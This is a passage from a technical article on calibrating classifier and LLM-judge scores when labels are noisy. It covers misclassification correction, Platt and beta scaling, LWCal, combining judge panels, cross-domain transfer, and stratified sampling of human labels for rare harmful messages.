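These results concern averages, such as a model's accuracy or win rate. Each point on a calibration curve is also an average, so a developer can apply PPI separately in each bin. But ten bins like the one above need 400 human labels and still leave a standard error of about 0.07 at every point, which is small enough to detect an error of 0.15 in a bin but not one of 0.05. The same labels give a standard error of about 0.02 for the mean gap over all ten bins, so a developer can use them to detect an offset much more reliably than to determine the curve's shape.

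Hanada and Futami extend misclassification correction to the whole curve. They replace each judge label $A$, which is 0 or 1, with a corrected label:

$$U = \frac{A - (1-\mathrm{Sp})}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}$$

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the correction changes a positive label to 1.118 and a negative one to −0.059. Neither is a valid probability for a single item, but the average of the corrected labels in each bin estimates the true share of positives. Putting these averages into the usual formula gives a corrected expected calibration error (ECE). Corrected labels are more spread out than ordinary ones, so each bin needs more judge labels for the same precision. That matters little if judge labels are cheap, but errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity affect every bin, and more judge labels don't reduce them.

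The correction uses the same error rates in every bin, so it can fail as the inverted formula did for the judge that was too strict on medical questions. A developer should therefore compare the corrected curve with human labels in at least two or three broad score ranges. A converted judge score $f(S)$ needs the same check, because it can have the right overall average and still be too high in one bin and too low in another.

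### Recalibrating the scores

Once the developer knows how the scores are wrong, recalibration can fix them for future use. In the formula for Platt scaling, $\sigma(az+b)$, $b$ corrects an offset and $a$ corrects scores that are too extreme or too close together. Beta calibration has three parameters and can correct high and low risks differently:

$$g(p) = \sigma\big(a\log p + b\log(1-p) + c\big)$$

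Setting $b=-a$ gives Platt scaling, and $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=0$ leaves the scores unchanged. Isotonic regression is more flexible than either method but needs more labels.

To correct a uniform offset, the developer only needs to estimate $b$ in Platt scaling, with $a$ fixed at 1. If the predicted risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error of $b$ is about $\sqrt{6/m}$ for $m$ human labels. A hundred labels then give a standard error of 0.24, so an offset of one unit of log-odds would be easy to detect. But if nearly all the predicted risks are around 0.01, a hundred labels give a standard error of about 1, and the developer can't distinguish that offset from zero.

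A map fitted only to judge labels moves the scores towards the judge's standard, however many labels there are. A developer can combine many judge labels with a few human ones in two reasonable ways. The first is to fit a flexible map to the judge labels, then use the human labels to estimate a single shift in log-odds. This works if the judge is stricter or more lenient than people by about the same factor at every score. The second, used by Hanada and Futami, is to put their corrected labels into the loss. This gives the right map on average if the error rates used for the judge are correct and don't depend on the score. With either method, the developer should test the result on human labels that were not used to fit it.

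### Methods that use no human labels

Some methods try to reduce the effect of wrong labels without identifying the correct ones. *LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a label is more likely to be wrong if the classifier assigns it a low probability. The method gives less weight to labels with a high cross-entropy loss, down to a minimum of 0.05, and then fits an isotonic map.

They tested it on nine datasets of tabular data, such as medical measurements, after flipping some of the training and calibration labels. These are the average ECEs on correct test labels:

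| Labels flipped | Raw scores | Ordinary isotonic regression | LWCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.197 | 0.151 | 0.074 |
| 30% | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.127 |
| 40% | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.198 |

These averages combine two kinds of noise. When errors were equally likely in both directions, LWCal reduced ECE from 0.191 to 0.080. When most errors were missed positives, the kind a too-lenient judge produces, its ECE was still 0.146, slightly worse than the 0.144 from ordinary isotonic regression.

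A more basic problem is that LWCal can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that reveals an offset. Suppose 25% of the items with a predicted risk of 0.10 are truly positive, and every label is correct. The positive labels have a high loss, so they get little weight. If the median loss over all items is 0.3 and the median absolute deviation is 0.2, the weights are 0.05 for positive labels and 0.66 for negative ones. The weighted share of positives is then about 2.5%, so LWCal would lower a risk that was already too low. It also gives full weight to mistakes that the classifier has learned from the judge, because their loss is low. I wouldn't use it to correct an offset in a classifier trained on judge labels.

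Hanada and Futami estimate the error rates of several unreliable labellers by comparing them with each other, without any true labels. With two labellers, they divide the items into a group with low predicted risk and a group with high predicted risk. In each group, they measure how often each labeller labels an item positive and how often both do. This gives six equations with six unknowns, namely the two error rates of each labeller and the true share of positives in each group. With three or more labellers, they don't need to divide the items by predicted risk.

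The equations have a unique solution if the labellers are better than chance, the groups have different shares of positives, and the labellers make independent mistakes among items with the same true label. The last condition is hard to meet with language-model judges. The method infers a judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree, and shared mistakes also increase agreement. Two copies of the same judge agree on everything, so the method would estimate that neither ever makes a mistake.

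Partly shared mistakes also cause a large error. For example, two judges might each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and each shares half of its false positives and half of its misses with the other. If 20% of the low-scoring items and 80% of the high-scoring ones are positive, the equations give a false-positive rate of 2.5% instead of 5%, and a miss rate of 5.4% instead of 10%. With these rates, misclassification correction turns the 5.85% from the rare-positives example into 3.7%, when the true share is 1%. Human labels avoid this problem because they measure each judge's error rates directly, whether or not the judges share mistakes.

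Developers can also use human labels to learn how much to trust each judge. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined the verdicts of many judges into a probability and calibrated it on true labels. In one test on RewardBench 2, a set of 1,865 comparisons between responses, using all 174 judges gave a cross-entropy loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. A judge that is right only 30% of the time can be as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because calibration can learn to reverse its verdicts. Li's theory assumes that judges make mistakes independently, but keeping more judges still gave better results after Li removed judges from the same model family.

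Li used half of each dataset for calibration, over 900 labelled comparisons in this case. With fewer labels, it is safer to combine the judges' outputs with a simple method, such as a weighted average. Seven judges that each answer yes or no can produce 128 patterns of verdicts, so 200 human labels would provide fewer than two per pattern on average. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared tables with one entry per verdict pattern against simpler methods. The simpler methods had a lower error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and number of labels, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11. Some of the human labels are also needed to choose the judges and validate the result, which leaves fewer for fitting.

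### Using a correction in another domain

A recalibration map that works for medical questions may not work for software tools. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) used 13 judges to test transfers between eight domains, including mathematics, programming and summarisation. Each judge stated the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers fitted a map to 24 items from one domain and tested it on 24 items from another, for a total of 1,176 transfers.

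Platt scaling fitted in another domain had a harm rate of 0.34, which appears to mean it made the probabilities worse in about a third of transfers. Temperature scaling fitted to 16 labels from the new domain had a harm rate of 0.09. It divides the log-odds by a constant, so it has only one parameter to estimate.

This is good evidence for collecting labels in the new domain, but not for stopping at 16. In the main set of 448 transfers, the raw scores had a mean squared error of 0.414, while always answering 0.5 would give 0.25. Temperature scaling could therefore reduce this error a lot just by moving extreme scores towards 0.5. It can't correct an offset, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Estimating an offset from 16 labels gives a standard error of about 0.6 units of log-odds, even if the scores are evenly spread.

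Afrin and Shihab also asked whether a developer could predict a bad transfer from the difference in accuracy between the two domains. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Unlabelled data from the new domain can't show whether a transfer will be bad either, because two domains can have identical texts and scores but different true labels. Any map chosen without labels must then be wrong in at least one of them.

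These labels came from answer keys, software tests and, in two domains, measures of word overlap, not from human annotators. The maps corrected the judges' own confidence rather than a trained classifier's scores. The argument about unlabelled data applies to both, but the harm rates could be quite different for a classifier.

### Which items to label when positives are rare

Random sampling wastes most of the human labels when positives are rare. At a base rate of 1%, 500 randomly chosen messages contain about five harmful ones, and the estimated base rate has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. It is better to sample more heavily from the high-scoring messages and then reweight the results. Here is a possible plan for 100,000 messages and 500 human labels:

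| Predicted risk | Messages | Truly harmful | Human labels | Expected harmful among them | Messages each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 90,000 | 90 | 200 | 0.2 | 450 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 8,000 | 240 | 150 | 4.5 | 53 |
| Above 0.1 | 2,000 | 670 | 150 | 50 | 13 |

The sample now contains about 55 harmful messages, so without reweighting the developer would estimate a base rate of 11%. To correct this, the developer multiplies each human label by the number of messages it represents. If the samples from the three groups contain 0, 5 and 50 harmful messages, the estimated total is 5 × 53.3 + 50 × 13.3, or about 930, which is close to the true 1,000. The standard error falls to 0.24 percentage points. Random sampling would need about 1,700 labels to achieve the same standard error.

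The weights affect a calibration curve only if items in the same bin had different chances of selection, as can happen when selection depends on the judge's verdict. For example, if a developer has people label every item that the judge marked harmful and a random tenth of the rest, each labeled item from the rest must count ten times.

The same weights work with PPI. If $\pi_j$ is the probability that the developer selected item $j$ for human labelling, the estimate for all $N$ items is

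$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\in L}\frac{y_j-\hat y_j}{\pi_j},$$

where $L$ is the set of human-labelled items. van der Laan and van der Laan show that ordinary PPI is a special case of an older method, augmented inverse-probability weighting, which uses weights of this kind. The selection probabilities must be known and greater than zero for every item. A developer who labels only the messages that the monitor flagged can't learn anything about the ones it missed.

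A judge can also help choose what people label. In the plan above, suppose the judge flags about 4,600 of the 90,000 low-scoring messages. Splitting the 200 human labels equally between the flagged and unflagged messages reduces the overall standard error from 0.24 to about 0.17 percentage points. The judge's mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the weights account for the judge's influence on which messages people label.

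Low-scoring messages are the hardest to check. If people find no harmful messages among 200 random ones from the lowest group, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. But the 95% upper limit on the group's share of harmful messages is about 1.5%, or more than 1,300 of its 90,000 messages. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require people to label about 3,000 messages and find none harmful.
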